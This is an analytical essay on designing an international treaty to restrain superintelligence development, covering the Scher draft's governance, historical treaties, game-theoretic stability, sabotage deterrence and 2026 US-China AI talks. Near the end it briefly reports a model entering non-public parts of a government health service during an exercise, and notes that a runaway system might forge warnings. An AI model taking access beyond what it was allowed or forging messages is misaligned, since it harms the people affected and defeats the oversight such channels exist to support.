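The Scher draft mostly follows the inspectorate model, but with a much smaller board. Its Executive Council would start with only the United States and China, which could admit other members and invite more states to join discussions without a vote. The Council would set policy, adopt the budget and approve short-notice inspections, always by consensus. Its members would also fund the body, which would avoid the need to collect contributions from 180 governments but would let either country leave it short of money.

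The Coalition Technical Body would do the day-to-day work, with divisions for tracking chips, checking their use, controlling research and handling intelligence. The Council would appoint its director-general for four years, renewable once, and could dismiss them at any time. Either country could veto the technical body's decisions. But in an emergency, the director-general could immediately impose 30-day changes to the training limits, the permitted cluster size or the boundaries of banned research.

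Scher and his co-authors want few decision-makers because a small group can change the rules quickly. Suppose each member independently has a 90% chance of agreeing to a necessary change. Two members would both agree 81% of the time, and five would all agree 59% of the time. All 35 members of a board like the IAEA's would agree 2.5% of the time.

This speed would leave the other countries with little say. An amendment, even one that rewrote the treaty's basic purposes, would take effect for everyone once the United States and China agreed on it. In the terms used earlier for critics, other members would have a voice but no veto, because the Council could ignore any changes they recommended. India could join a treaty with a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP and later find that two rivals had lowered the cap for everyone, or had granted exemptions that suited their own companies.

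The draft's defence is that these two countries already have most of the power over AI and that no agreement works without them. This is a good reason to give each of them a veto, but a weaker reason to deny everyone else a vote. The Council could still set technical limits quickly, while changes to the treaty's purposes, exit terms or voting rules could require the consent of, say, two-thirds of all members. The Chemical Weapons Convention already has separate procedures for technical changes and amendments.

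### The Baruch Plan

Governments have tried once before to put a new and dangerous technology under a single world authority. On 14 June 1946, the American financier Bernard Baruch presented a plan to the UN's new Atomic Energy Commission. Under the plan, an International Atomic Development Authority would own or manage all potentially dangerous nuclear activity, starting with uranium mines. It would license and inspect all other nuclear activity, do its own research and promote peaceful uses. Once these controls were working, the United States would stop making bombs, dispose of the ones it had and hand over what it knew. Ho and colleagues still list the authority as a model for a body that holds a dangerous technology.

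Baruch had taken most of this from an earlier State Department report, but he added punishments for violators and insisted that no country could use its Security Council veto to escape them. The Soviet Union expected to be outvoted in almost any UN body, so it saw the veto as its main protection. Five days later its delegate, Andrei Gromyko, countered with a plan that kept the veto and reversed the order. States would ban the bomb first, destroy existing stocks within three months, and work out controls afterwards.

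Each order left one side exposed. Under Baruch's, the Soviet Union would open its territory and give up its own programme while the United States kept its bombs and had a large say in when the controls were good enough. Under Gromyko's, the United States would disarm before anyone could check for a Soviet bomb programme, which already existed. The commission approved Baruch's approach in December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not work without Soviet consent. Talks continued without result, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949. Historians disagree about whether better terms could have saved the plan, since Stalin badly wanted a bomb and many in Washington did not want to give theirs up.

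An AI treaty would also have to settle who acts first. The United States leads China in models and, by a much wider margin, in chips, and a freeze would leave China behind on both. The Scher draft handles the order of steps better than the Baruch Plan did, because all parties would declare their large computing clusters by the same deadline. No party would have to destroy existing models before the others opened to inspection.

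The draft gives the United States and China the veto Gromyko wanted. A short-notice inspection needs the Council's consensus, so either country could block an inspection of its own territory. Neither could be formally found to have broken the treaty without its own vote. To compensate, the draft lets both countries gather their own intelligence, gives them everything the technical body learns, and allows any party to act alone against a violator, with force as a last resort. The treaty between them would therefore depend on each country's ability to detect the other's violations and threaten a response.

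The analogy fails in other ways. In 1946 only one government had the bomb, whereas private companies in at least two countries now build advanced AI. International control of uranium mines would have disturbed few people's lives, but AI already has billions of users, as Ho and colleagues note. A model, unlike a dismantled bomb, may also survive as a copy after it is deleted. The incentives may be better this time, however, because superintelligence might overpower the state that built it, as Miotti argues, rather than give that state power over others. But the two governments have not seen an event like Hiroshima that could convince them of this danger.

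### Changing a limit every year

Suppose that research continues despite the ban, so the 10²⁴ FLOP cap has to fall by two-thirds each year. If the members fail to agree three times in a row, a developer at the old cap could build a model that would have taken 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP at the start, more than GPT-4 took. Under a consensus rule, the old cap stays in place when members disagree, so a member that wants a looser limit can get one by withholding agreement. Even the two-member Council, agreeing 81% of the time, would have only a 43% chance of making four yearly cuts in a row.

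Majority voting would be far more reliable. With five members who each agree 90% of the time, a majority would approve a cut 99% of the time. But a majority could outvote the United States or China, and neither is likely to join on those terms. Trager and colleagues describe compromises such as votes weighted by GDP or permanent seats for powerful states, which give up some fairness to keep those states in.

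Under delegation, governments no longer make the yearly decision. ICAO's council can adopt a standard by a two-thirds vote, and it takes effect after about three months unless a majority of all member states object. However, any country can declare that it will follow a different rule. Such exceptions are workable in aviation, but a training cap probably wouldn't work if a country with a leading developer claimed one. The Scher draft's emergency power is faster and binds everyone, but only for 30 days. If one Council member then refuses to approve the change, the old cap returns.

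Writing the reduction into the treaty might work better. The cap would fall by two-thirds every year unless the Council agreed to stop it, so the limit would keep tightening during a deadlock. But the schedule could be wrong. If the research ban worked, the cap would keep falling for no reason and would soon restrict harmless projects. A sudden advance could make even the scheduled cap too high. The technical body could correct for both problems by publishing a yearly estimate of progress, which a formula fixed in the treaty would turn into a cap. Governments would then fight over who makes the estimate, but settling that once is easier than agreeing on a new cap every year.

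### Leaving the treaty

Every change to a limit also gives members a reason to leave. The Non-Proliferation Treaty lets a state withdraw on three months' notice. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a nuclear bomb in 2006. The Scher draft would require 12 months' notice. During that year, the departing state would have to hand over or disable its large chip clusters and advanced chip-making equipment, and it could still face military action afterwards if it pursued superintelligence.

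Those terms might bind a small country, but if the United States left, only the threat of conflict with China could make it give up its chips. The terms could also discourage countries from joining, especially when two other governments can rewrite the treaty after those countries sign. A fairer treaty might let states without a vote leave more easily, as long as their large clusters stay under inspection.

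Some designs rely on hardware instead of promises. Scher and his co-authors mention switches that would let the United States and China permanently shut down each other's clusters, chips that stop working unless several countries keep renewing their licences, and data centres in third countries that could seize them. Forethought would give the leaders of every founding country access to kill switches and split each model's encrypted weights among those countries, so that none could leave with a working copy. These measures would make leaving much less useful, but they would also let a hacker, or an ally in an unrelated dispute, switch off systems that hospitals and banks depend on.

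Forethought's treaty would also be temporary. Permanent arrangements would have to replace it within five years of AGI arriving or by 2045, whichever came first. Intelsat began with temporary rules, and the permanent ones that took effect in 1973 reduced American voting power. But the United States had less to lose from sharing satellites than it would from sharing superintelligence, and by the deadline it might be strong enough to ignore its partners.

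### Who would check the body itself

An agency that can stop a country's training runs can also make mistakes, favour a company or leak secrets. The IAEA answers to its members in several ways. The Buenos Aires Times' *IAEA board backs Grossi as head for second term to 2027* explains that the board chooses the IAEA's head and all the members have to approve the choice, although they treat this as a formality. Member states also see the results of internal audits and evaluations, and the European Union comments on them at board meetings.

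The director-general in the Scher draft would answer only to the Council. This protects against an official who sides with one power, since the other could veto the decision, but it doesn't help when both powers want the same thing, such as strict limits for everyone else and generous exemptions for themselves. Any member could complain that a rival had broken the rules or misused force, but the Council would judge the complaint. The draft sets up no separate court to hear complaints against the Council.

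Trager and colleagues point to a different model, the Forest Stewardship Council, which certifies timber. Its assembly has environmental, social and economic chambers with equal voting power, so industry can't outvote the other two. States are unlikely to let such an assembly set a training cap, but they might let one choose the auditors, receive complaints and publish the reasons for each exemption, none of which would slow down an emergency decision. An AI body would also need judges whom its Council could not dismiss, because otherwise only the two governments most able to abuse the body could correct it.

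## Why states join treaties, stay out or cheat

No world police force can stop a government from refusing to sign a treaty, or from signing it and then breaking it. The economist Scott Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, therefore asked which agreements members would keep out of self-interest. In a self-enforcing agreement, no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining. *Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation* (2026) calls these conditions internal and external stability. Economists used them in the 1980s to study price-fixing cartels, which have a similar problem because each firm would like the others to keep prices high while it undercuts them.

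### An example with ten states

Suppose ten states can each hold back from dangerous AI development. A state that holds back loses 3.5 points, but the lower risk gives every state, including that one, 1 point. A state acting alone would have a net loss of 2.5 points, so none holds back. A group that acts for its members' joint benefit holds back only if it has at least four members, because with three, the group would gain only 3 points for each member that held back, less than the 3.5 that member would lose.

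| Members | Each member gets | Each outsider gets | Total for all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 or fewer | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 4 | 26 |
| 5 | 1.5 | 5 | 32.5 |
| 9 | 5.5 | 9 | 58.5 |
| 10 | 6.5 | – | 65 |

A group of four is stable. If one member left, the other three would stop restraining themselves, and the state that left would get 0 instead of 0.5. An outsider that joined would get 1.5 instead of 4. A group of five is unstable because any member could leave and get 4 instead of 1.5 while the other four carried on. So the group stays at four, and the ten states gain 26 in total, compared with 65 if all of them took part. Each outsider also gets eight times as much as a member, so every state would rather be one of the six outsiders, and even the group of four may be slow to form.

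Larger groups can be stable, but mostly when they achieve little. If each state gave up 8.5 points by showing restraint, instead of 3.5, a group would need nine members and would achieve 13.5 of a possible 15 points. This matches what Barrett calls a depressing result in *International Cooperation and the International Commons*, that cooperation is often hardest where it would do the most good.

Paying outsiders to join doesn't solve the problem by itself. In the original example, the four members would together gain 4 points if a fifth joined, and the newcomer would need only 2.5 in compensation, so each member could pay 0.625 and still benefit. But with five members, the group no longer collapses when one leaves, so any of the payers could leave and get 4 points instead of 0.875, as long as the others kept cooperating. Barrett similarly finds that payments alone have almost no effect on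 how much cooperation states can sustain.

Penalizing outsiders works better. Once the group has four members, an outsider always gets 2.5 points more than it would by joining, so a penalty above 2.5 makes joining worthwhile and all ten states take part. But real penalties may depend on the size of the group. If each member's trade embargo takes 0.5 points from an outsider, four members can take only 2 points, which is too few, while six can take 3. A group of four might then never grow, although six states that joined together would soon bring in the rest.

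### Weak promises and weak penalties

Barrett argues that a treaty able to deter states from staying out can also deter its members from cheating. The worst a cheat can do is behave like an outsider, so a penalty big enough to deter outsiders will also deter cheats, and smaller violations need only smaller penalties. This assumes that somebody notices the violation.

The threat also has to be credible. Punishing another country usually hurts the countries that do it, and larger penalties hurt them more. Governments can avoid the problem by promising very little. Everyone then joins and complies, but members still free ride by each doing less than they should.

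*Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (Barrett, 2008) argues that a climate treaty has to attract members, make them comply and require large cuts, and that the 1997 Kyoto Protocol failed on all three. The United States never ratified it. China and India joined, but it did not require them to cut emissions. Canada joined with an emissions target and was 30% above it in 2005. Every member complied with the earlier Framework Convention on Climate Change, but that treaty didn't require any of them to cut emissions. Many signatures on an AI agreement would similarly be weak evidence of restraint.

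Penalties can change a superpower's behaviour when the stakes are modest. In 2002 the United States imposed tariffs on steel imports, which the World Trade Organization (WTO) ruled illegal. WTO rules let the European Union retaliate with its own tariffs, and it chose products such as citrus fruit from Florida, a crucial state in the coming presidential election. President George W. Bush lifted the steel tariffs shortly before the EU's were due to start. The United States never considered leaving the WTO, because membership was worth far more to it than protecting steel. Similar penalties would probably not persuade a government to give up superintelligence if it expected the technology to decide the balance of world power.

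### When one holdout is enough

With most kinds of pollution, countries that cut their emissions do some good even if others do nothing. Superintelligence may be different, because a single state that built an uncontrollable system could undo the benefit of everyone else's restraint. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* estimates that even a joint pause by the United States and China might last only a couple of years before somebody else caught up.

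Suppose instead that each of the ten states gets 10 points if all of them hold back, and nothing if even one does not. Holding back still takes 3.5 points from each state, so full participation leaves each with 6.5. If one state leaves, it gets 0 along with everyone else, so it no longer gains by free riding. But no state has a reason to start unless it expects all the others to follow, and the last one to join can demand a lot in return, since the other nine stand to gain 58.5 points between them. A state that thinks superintelligence would be safe, or would make that state supreme, may refuse anything the others are willing to offer.

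How much a partial agreement helps depends on the danger. If the worry is that criminals will misuse models, a partial agreement is useful, because fewer reckless developers probably means less harm. If the worry is a single system that nobody can control, a partial agreement mostly delays the danger. But very few countries could build such a system soon, so a treaty would need restraint from perhaps a handful of states, plus some control over who else gets the chips.

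*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) argues that an agreement's stability depends on how much the first state to defect improves its chance of winning the AI race. A member of an agreement that relies on verification could suddenly start racing, but it may gain little if its rival notices and does the same. With monitoring close to real time, the defector would have to do something decisive within hours.

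The Scher draft lets countries keep their chips, and its commentary acknowledges that a country might break out of the treaty before others could stop it. If states dismantled their chips and chip factories instead, rebuilding them might take a decade or more. But people would lose the AI services they already use, and it would be much harder to win support for the treaty.

### How well treaties have worked

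In 2022, Steven Hoffman and colleagues published a study in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* that tried to measure whether treaties achieve their aims. The project took ten years, Hoffman wrote for Democracy Without Borders. The team searched 11 databases, went through 24,096 records and found 224 studies that used numbers to estimate a treaty's effects. Only about 82 had enough detail to combine statistically, and the final analysis covered 53 treaties, co-author Mathieu Poirier says in Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?*

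Treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects. In the other five areas (the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security), the team found no significant effect in the intended direction. The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child had the worst results, including an association with more child labour. In *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, Poirier and Hoffman suggest that repressive governments may sign human rights treaties for the diplomatic rewards, knowing they will face few consequences for breaking them.

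The team also compared four features of treaties outside trade and finance: complaint procedures, oversight, transparency and enforcement (such as financial sanctions or expulsion from a treaty body). Only enforcement was associated with better results. Treaties negotiated by smaller groups of countries also seemed to do better. These findings roughly match Barrett's theory, and they count against proposals that rely on public reports to embarrass AI companies into changing their behavior.

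The effects were larger when researchers measured them at signing than at ratification or entry into force. This is hard to reconcile with the emphasis on enforcement, because nobody can legally enforce a treaty that is not yet in force. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that the attention and social pressure of negotiations may change behaviour more than the law does. Alternatively, governments may often sign when they are already changing course.

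The second explanation reflects a general problem in this research, since states choose which treaties to join. *The Constraining Power of International Treaties* (2005) defends earlier findings against the charge that this selection produced them, and argues that a treaty can both attract willing states and hold them to their commitments. But the two effects are hard to separate, including in studies of treaty design. States may accept penalties mainly in treaties they already intend to keep, in which case copying the penalties into an AI treaty would achieve less than the averages suggest.

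Finding no significant effect also doesn't prove that there was none, especially where few studies exist. The team converted results to Z-statistics, which divide an estimated effect by its uncertainty. These show how clearly an effect stands out from the noise, but not how large it is. The published plan for the research, *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, concentrated on health and the social conditions behind it, so the research was not designed mainly to test whether arms treaties prevent wars or weapons. *Lessons for COP30*, an article on the website Earth.Org, exaggerates the study's reach by calling it an analysis of 250,000 agreements, which is roughly the number of treaties in existence.

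Even for a treaty as famous as the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, there is still room to disagree about how much it has limited the spread of nuclear weapons. CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?* notes that only one country has left and that none has produced nuclear weapons while subject to the treaty and its inspections. But countries that didn't want a bomb had every reason to join. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT’s Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* counts 13 statistical studies of the question, with varying results, and examines whether statistics can answer it at all.

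Poirier and Hoffman conclude that new treaties outside trade and finance are unlikely to be worth the effort unless they include enforcement. Their data can't support so strong a conclusion, since they cover only 53 treaties, none about advanced AI. But Barrett reached a similar conclusion from theory, so anyone who proposes an AI treaty without penalties should have to explain why members would keep to it.

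### The ozone treaty

The Montreal Protocol is the usual example of a treaty that worked. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals used in refrigerators and spray cans, were destroying the ozone layer, which protects people from ultraviolet light. In 1987, 24 countries negotiated limits on them. Every UN member later ratified the protocol, and the world had phased out CFCs by 2010, according to *Accounting for unintended consequences of resource policy*. Earth.Org reports a 98% reduction in all ozone-depleting substances.

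Members agreed not to trade in these chemicals with outsiders. Barrett explains that this threat was credible because members had a selfish reason to carry it out. If production had moved to countries outside the treaty, a problem known as trade leakage, members would have paid for cuts that achieved little. The protocol also took effect only after at least 11 states, representing two-thirds of world consumption, had ratified it, so a trade ban would hurt outsiders from the first day. When Russia later threatened not to comply, other members threatened to restrict its trade, and Russia backed down. The protocol also allowed members to restrict goods made with the chemicals, but they never had to.

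Rich countries covered poorer countries' costs of complying. Barrett thinks this made it fair to threaten countries that had done little to cause the problem and had less interest in solving it. The payments also created a new problem, because somebody had to make sure the rich countries kept making them.

An AI treaty could copy parts of the ozone treaty. If its members stopped training stronger models, customers might move to models from outside, so the members would have a reason to keep those products out. But customs officers can stop a shipment of refrigerators much more easily than a file of model weights. The ozone treaty also had an advantage that AI lacks, because chemical companies soon had affordable substitutes for CFCs and people could keep their refrigerators. Narrow AI tools, such as medical imaging programs, could replace some of what general systems do, but a country that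 wants the most capable system won't accept them as a substitute.

### The germ weapons treaty

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons. It has no inspectors or penalties. A state that suspects a violation can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

The Soviet Union helped to write the Biological Weapons Convention and then secretly expanded its own programme, which came to employ tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military site in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments suspected the truth, but they learned the programme's scale only after a senior scientist defected in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted the violation in 1992. Some of the programme's scientists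 later said they had assumed that the Americans were cheating too. The United States had given up its offensive programme in 1969, but the convention gave neither side a way to check.

The convention still did some good. *Our WMD treaties are working* includes it among agreements that have helped curb the spread and use of the most devastating weapons, though some have had more impact than others. Most countries have probably never had a biological weapons programme, and there is a strong taboo against such weapons. A treaty that restrains most states but fails to stop one huge violator can still be worth having when the weapons stay in storage, but a single violator might be enough to defeat a ban on superintelligence.

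### Rewards for joining an AI treaty

Most countries have no company close to the frontier, so a ban on frontier training would have little immediate effect on them. They would still give up the chance to build such companies later, and might have to accept inspectors. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reviews several rewards that could make up for this, including a share of AI resources and technology, and a place in a joint safety laboratory. It also cites work by Claire Dennis and others suggesting that leading states might share AI willingly, because doing so would win them customers abroad.

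Some rewards for joining a treaty are easier to withdraw than others. A country that broke the treaty could lose access to a foreign data centre the next day, but it would keep any copy it had of a model's weights. Offering only access therefore makes the treaty easier to enforce, but also gives the country a good reason to build its own data centres. Chips are somewhere in between, because a country keeps the ones it has but needs new ones every few years to stay competitive.

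The Scher draft encourages states to join by giving members access to AI infrastructure for approved uses and denying it to outsiders. Only members may own or operate AI chips and chip-making equipment that could lead to superintelligence if unsupervised. In the ten-state example, access worth 3 points to a country would be enough to make it join.

This would put heavy pressure on a country like Brazil, which buys its leading chips abroad, less on China, which makes some of its own, and very little on the United States, whose companies design the best ones. The import ban that Trager and colleagues propose for uncertified countries would be a powerful incentive if the United States and China both enforced it. If only one did, uncertified countries could trade with the other.

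No package of rewards seems likely to bring in the two leading powers, which would have to join mainly because they feared the alternative.

### Sanctions and force in the Scher draft

A member that suspects another of cheating would first ask for an explanation. The accused would have to acknowledge the request within 36 hours and answer within five days. The Chemical Weapons Convention, the model for this procedure, allows ten days for an answer. If the treaty's Executive Council found a violation, it could order more monitoring, require the country to give up AI hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend what the draft calls Protective Actions.

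Protective Actions include cyberattacks on AI projects, seizure of chips and military strikes on data centres. Any member could take them against any country, inside or outside the treaty, if it had "credible evidence" of work towards superintelligence. Except in emergencies, it would first have to try measures such as sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the Security Council. The action would have to be proportionate, and the attacker would publish an explanation of its targets and its conditions for stopping. It could not annex territory or overthrow the government. Other members would promise not to retaliate and not to treat a measured attack as aggression.

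Scher and his co-authors write that many treaties leave such threats unspoken, and that spelling them out makes deterrence clearer and misuse harder. They cite precedents including Stuxnet, a computer worm reportedly built by the United States and Israel that wrecked Iranian centrifuges around 2010, and the air strikes both countries made on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. These examples show that states are willing to attack a weaker country's programme. They give much less evidence that one nuclear power would bomb another's data centres, or that the country attacked would keep a promise not to retaliate.

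The attacker would also judge its own evidence, at least at first, because the Council would review the attack only later. Even then, the Council's two founding members could block any finding against themselves. The draft bases the right to attack on self-defence under Article 51 of the UN Charter. That article refers to a state that has suffered an armed attack, and many international lawyers reject any right to strike before an attack is imminent. A large training run is not an attack in the ordinary sense. States could agree to different rules among themselves, but a country that never joined the treaty wouldn't have agreed to them.

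Sanctions did not stop North Korea from building nuclear weapons, so some threat of force may still be necessary if the danger is as great as the draft assumes. But a government that thinks superintelligence is much less dangerous would be agreeing to a new justification for war in return for a benefit it doubts.

### Threatening to sabotage a rival

In 2025, Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, proposed in *Superintelligence Strategy* that states could restrain each other through threats alone. They argue that a great power would fear for its survival if a rival were about to build superintelligence alone. As IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* summarises the argument, that power would therefore launch cyberattacks on the rival's data centres or even bomb them. If every state expects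 this, none has much reason to try building it alone.

They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, and think the world is already close to it. To keep it stable, they recommend that states explain in advance how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities, and let rivals see enough of what happens inside. The idea is attractive because mutual deterrence would slow both sides down, as *Against racing to AGI* points out, and because it doesn't need a two-thirds vote in the US Senate.

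The comparison with nuclear weapons has a serious flaw. Nuclear deterrence works by retaliation, so a state can wait until missiles are on their way. Under MAIM, a state has to attack before its rival succeeds, as AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* explains. It must therefore estimate how close the rival is to succeeding, and the rival has a strong incentive to hide its progress.

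Suppose a state would lose 100 points if its rival built superintelligence, and 20 points from the rival's retaliation if it attacked the project. It should attack once it thinks the rival's chance of success is above 20% if an attack would always work, or above 40% if an attack would work half the time. The rival doesn't know these numbers. It may think its latest training run has a 5% chance of reaching superintelligence and carry on, while the first state puts the chance at 45% and launches missiles.

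Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, adds that states would find it hard to tell who had sabotaged them, and might not be able to retaliate effectively. A training run could fail because of sabotage or an ordinary bug, and a nervous government might guess wrong. *Refining MAIM*, from MIRI, which also published the Scher draft, says the proposal's thresholds are unclear and impossible to monitor, and expresses doubt that sabotage could stop a rival's progress. A cyberattack may set a developer back a few weeks and prompt it to improve its security. *Against racing to AGI* warns that if projects become very hard to sabotage, only the threat of missile attacks will remain, which would be dangerously unstable.

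Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, a US research institute, call the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* replies that the pursuit of total dominance is the coercive act and that sabotage would be self-defence. It acknowledges that few governments yet see building superintelligence as a grave provocation, but predicts that attitudes will adapt, as they did to nuclear deterrence. That took years, during which the United States and the Soviet Union came close to nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962.

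A treaty could remove some of this uncertainty. Under the Scher draft, both sides would know that training above 10²⁴ FLOP was forbidden, and inspectors could often show whether a site had exceeded the limit. A government could then respond to a measured violation and would have less need to guess at its rival's progress. The draft's ban on research sets no such clear limit, so a state that suspected a secret research team would still have to decide on uncertain evidence whether to attack.

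## What the United States and China have agreed

The United States and China have agreed to hold talks on AI and to warn each other of serious incidents. They haven't agreed to limit training, research or chips, and neither has offered to admit inspectors. They published no joint text on AI, so the details come from separate statements that don't fully match.

### From Beijing to Washington

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in San Francisco in November 2023 to hold a dialogue on AI, and officials held the first round in Geneva in May 2024, according to Fudan University. The next official talks came more than two years later, under Trump.

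At the Beijing summit of 14–15 May 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to resume talks between their governments about AI. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, told CNBC that keeping the American lead was "of utmost importance" and that this lead was why Beijing wanted to discuss guardrails (Lawder, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*, 2026). By July, Chinese state media and commentators were arguing instead that Washington wanted the talks because it feared China was gaining the advantage (Asia Times, 2026).

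On 20 September Bessent and the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, met China's vice premier, He Lifeng, at JPMorgan's headquarters in New York. Bessent proposed that each government notify the other of AI incidents serious enough to count as national security events. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he presented this as a communication channel and nothing like a treaty. China's trade negotiator called the talks "not bad", but the Chinese account left out the proposal. China's Commerce Ministry later described the meeting as the first dialogue on AI within the two countries' trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

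Xi arrived at the White House four days later. He asked for safeguards that would keep AI "under human control", and Trump resisted new curbs, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). On 26 September, after the summit, both governments announced an AI dialogue and an incident channel. They also agreed to sign a memorandum on preventing crises between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

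### Two accounts of the same agreement

| | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Name | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Next meeting | By November | In November |
| Subjects | Risks and benefits, testing before release, human authority over important decisions | Risks and benefits |
| Incident channel | Swift notice of a serious incident involving a country's own SI models | A channel for "AI-related incidents" |

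According to the White House statement in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), both leaders accepted Trump's term "super intelligence". The Chinese official news agency's report that day, Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), uses only "artificial intelligence". If "super intelligence" covers only the most capable systems, the United States might not expect a warning about a cheap model that criminals had used to attack a hospital, while China might.

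The American wording also assigns each warning to the country whose model caused the incident. That works when a company runs the model on its own computers. But if someone in a third country downloads a Chinese model and uses it to attack an American bank, the Chinese government may know less about the attack than the American government does.

Bessent added two subjects in a speech in New York on 10 November. He expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command", according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). China's public summary listed neither, as EconoTimes points out in *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

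That omission is weak evidence of disagreement, because China's statement was a single page with few details. Xi himself had asked for human control in September. Testing before release may be more contentious. China already requires security assessments for many public AI services, though these focus on political content, while the White House accord of September left testing to the companies. A Chinese official might reasonably ask what the United States was offering in exchange. But the subject isn't taboo in China. An opinion article by Gilad Abiri in Caixin, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) ("What the China-US AI dialogue should discuss next"), proposes that the two governments discuss what developers must do before releasing a system.

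Some Chinese expectations went further than anything Bessent had described. Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account linked to China's state broadcaster, set out an agenda for November in Wallstreetcn's *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* ("What the November dialogue will discuss"). It wanted the two sides to define "major risk" and serious loss of control, and to settle which incidents to report, how fast, with what information, and what should happen if a side fails to report. Someone close to the Chinese negotiators told Yuyuan Tantian that there had been too little time in September for such specifics.

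### What happened in November

The details of the new dialogue may not be settled yet. On 8 October a reporter asked China's foreign ministry when the dialogue would first meet and whether senior officials would attend. The spokesperson, Mao Ning, referred the question to the department in charge, according to Wallstreetcn's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？* ("When will the dialogue first meet?"). By 17 November the governments had not announced a date.

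Trump and Xi then met for an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific economies. Bessent had said this meeting would advance the AI dialogue. On 24 November, Caixin still described the next round as due that month, and neither government appears to have reported a separate round by early December. The round may have been delayed, officials may have met without announcing it, or both governments may regard the leaders' meeting as enough.

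Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had agreed in Shenzhen that humans should "always be involved in any military decisions" that AI systems make. Later in the interview he described a narrower rule, that neither side should launch a "major military operation" without a human involved. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans* (2026) quotes both versions. A warship's defences, for example, may have to fire at incoming missiles faster than a person can react, which the first version would seem to forbid and the second would allow. Even the narrower version goes beyond the agreement that Biden and Xi reached in November 2024, which covered only decisions to use nuclear weapons (Ford, *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry*, 2026).

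BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports a broader agreement on minimum safety measures but doesn't list them. Trump said he and Xi discussed superintelligence without going into its definition. At the same summit, Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI, while Xi urged the two countries to address its security risks together, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

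### How a warning would work

If an American company's model broke into a Chinese port's computers during testing, someone would first have to decide whether the incident was serious enough to report. The only public guide is Bessent's phrase "national security events", which leaves many cases open. In June 2026, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service during an internal exercise. OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. Officials could reasonably disagree about whether a similar break-in at a Chinese ministry would warrant a warning.

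The company will probably know about the break-in before its government does. Washington can warn Beijing only after the company reports it, so the channel needs a domestic reporting rule with a short deadline. It also needs an official on duty at all hours who can send a message without first convening the cabinet. Neither government has said who would staff the channel.

The message should explain what the model did, whether it is still active and how to block it. More detail would help the port's engineers, but it might expose a secret weakness in American software or reveal what the model can do. A standard form, agreed in advance in both languages, would at least prevent arguments about wording during an emergency.

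The Chinese official who receives the message then has to know that it is genuine. The two governments could exchange secret codes beforehand and use equipment that isn't connected to the internet. Verification matters more for AI than it did for nuclear weapons, because the system causing the emergency may be able to enter networks and write convincing forgeries.

Finally, somebody has to answer the call, ask questions and hold back any retaliation while the facts become clearer. When the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from the US defence secretary. Leaders could also have only minutes to judge whether the other government had attacked if an AI system interfered with a nuclear command network, according to American and Chinese security experts cited in AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards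 for AI risks* (2026).

### When the two sides define an incident differently

Christopher LaRoche argued in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that the two countries have no shared criteria for when to give notice and no common understanding of how to respond. According to EconoTimes's summary of his argument, one side could then mistake a technical failure for an attack.

A channel could even make this mistake more likely. Suppose Beijing at first thinks an intrusion is equally likely to be an accident or an attack. It believes that Washington would report 90% of accidents and would falsely describe an attack as an accident 10% of the time. Beijing should then put the chance of an attack at 10% if a warning arrives and 90% if none does. But suppose American officials use a stricter definition of a serious incident than Beijing expects, and report only 30% of accidents. Seven in ten accidents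 would then bring no warning, and Beijing would put the chance of an attack at 90% in each case, instead of the 50% it would have assumed without a channel.

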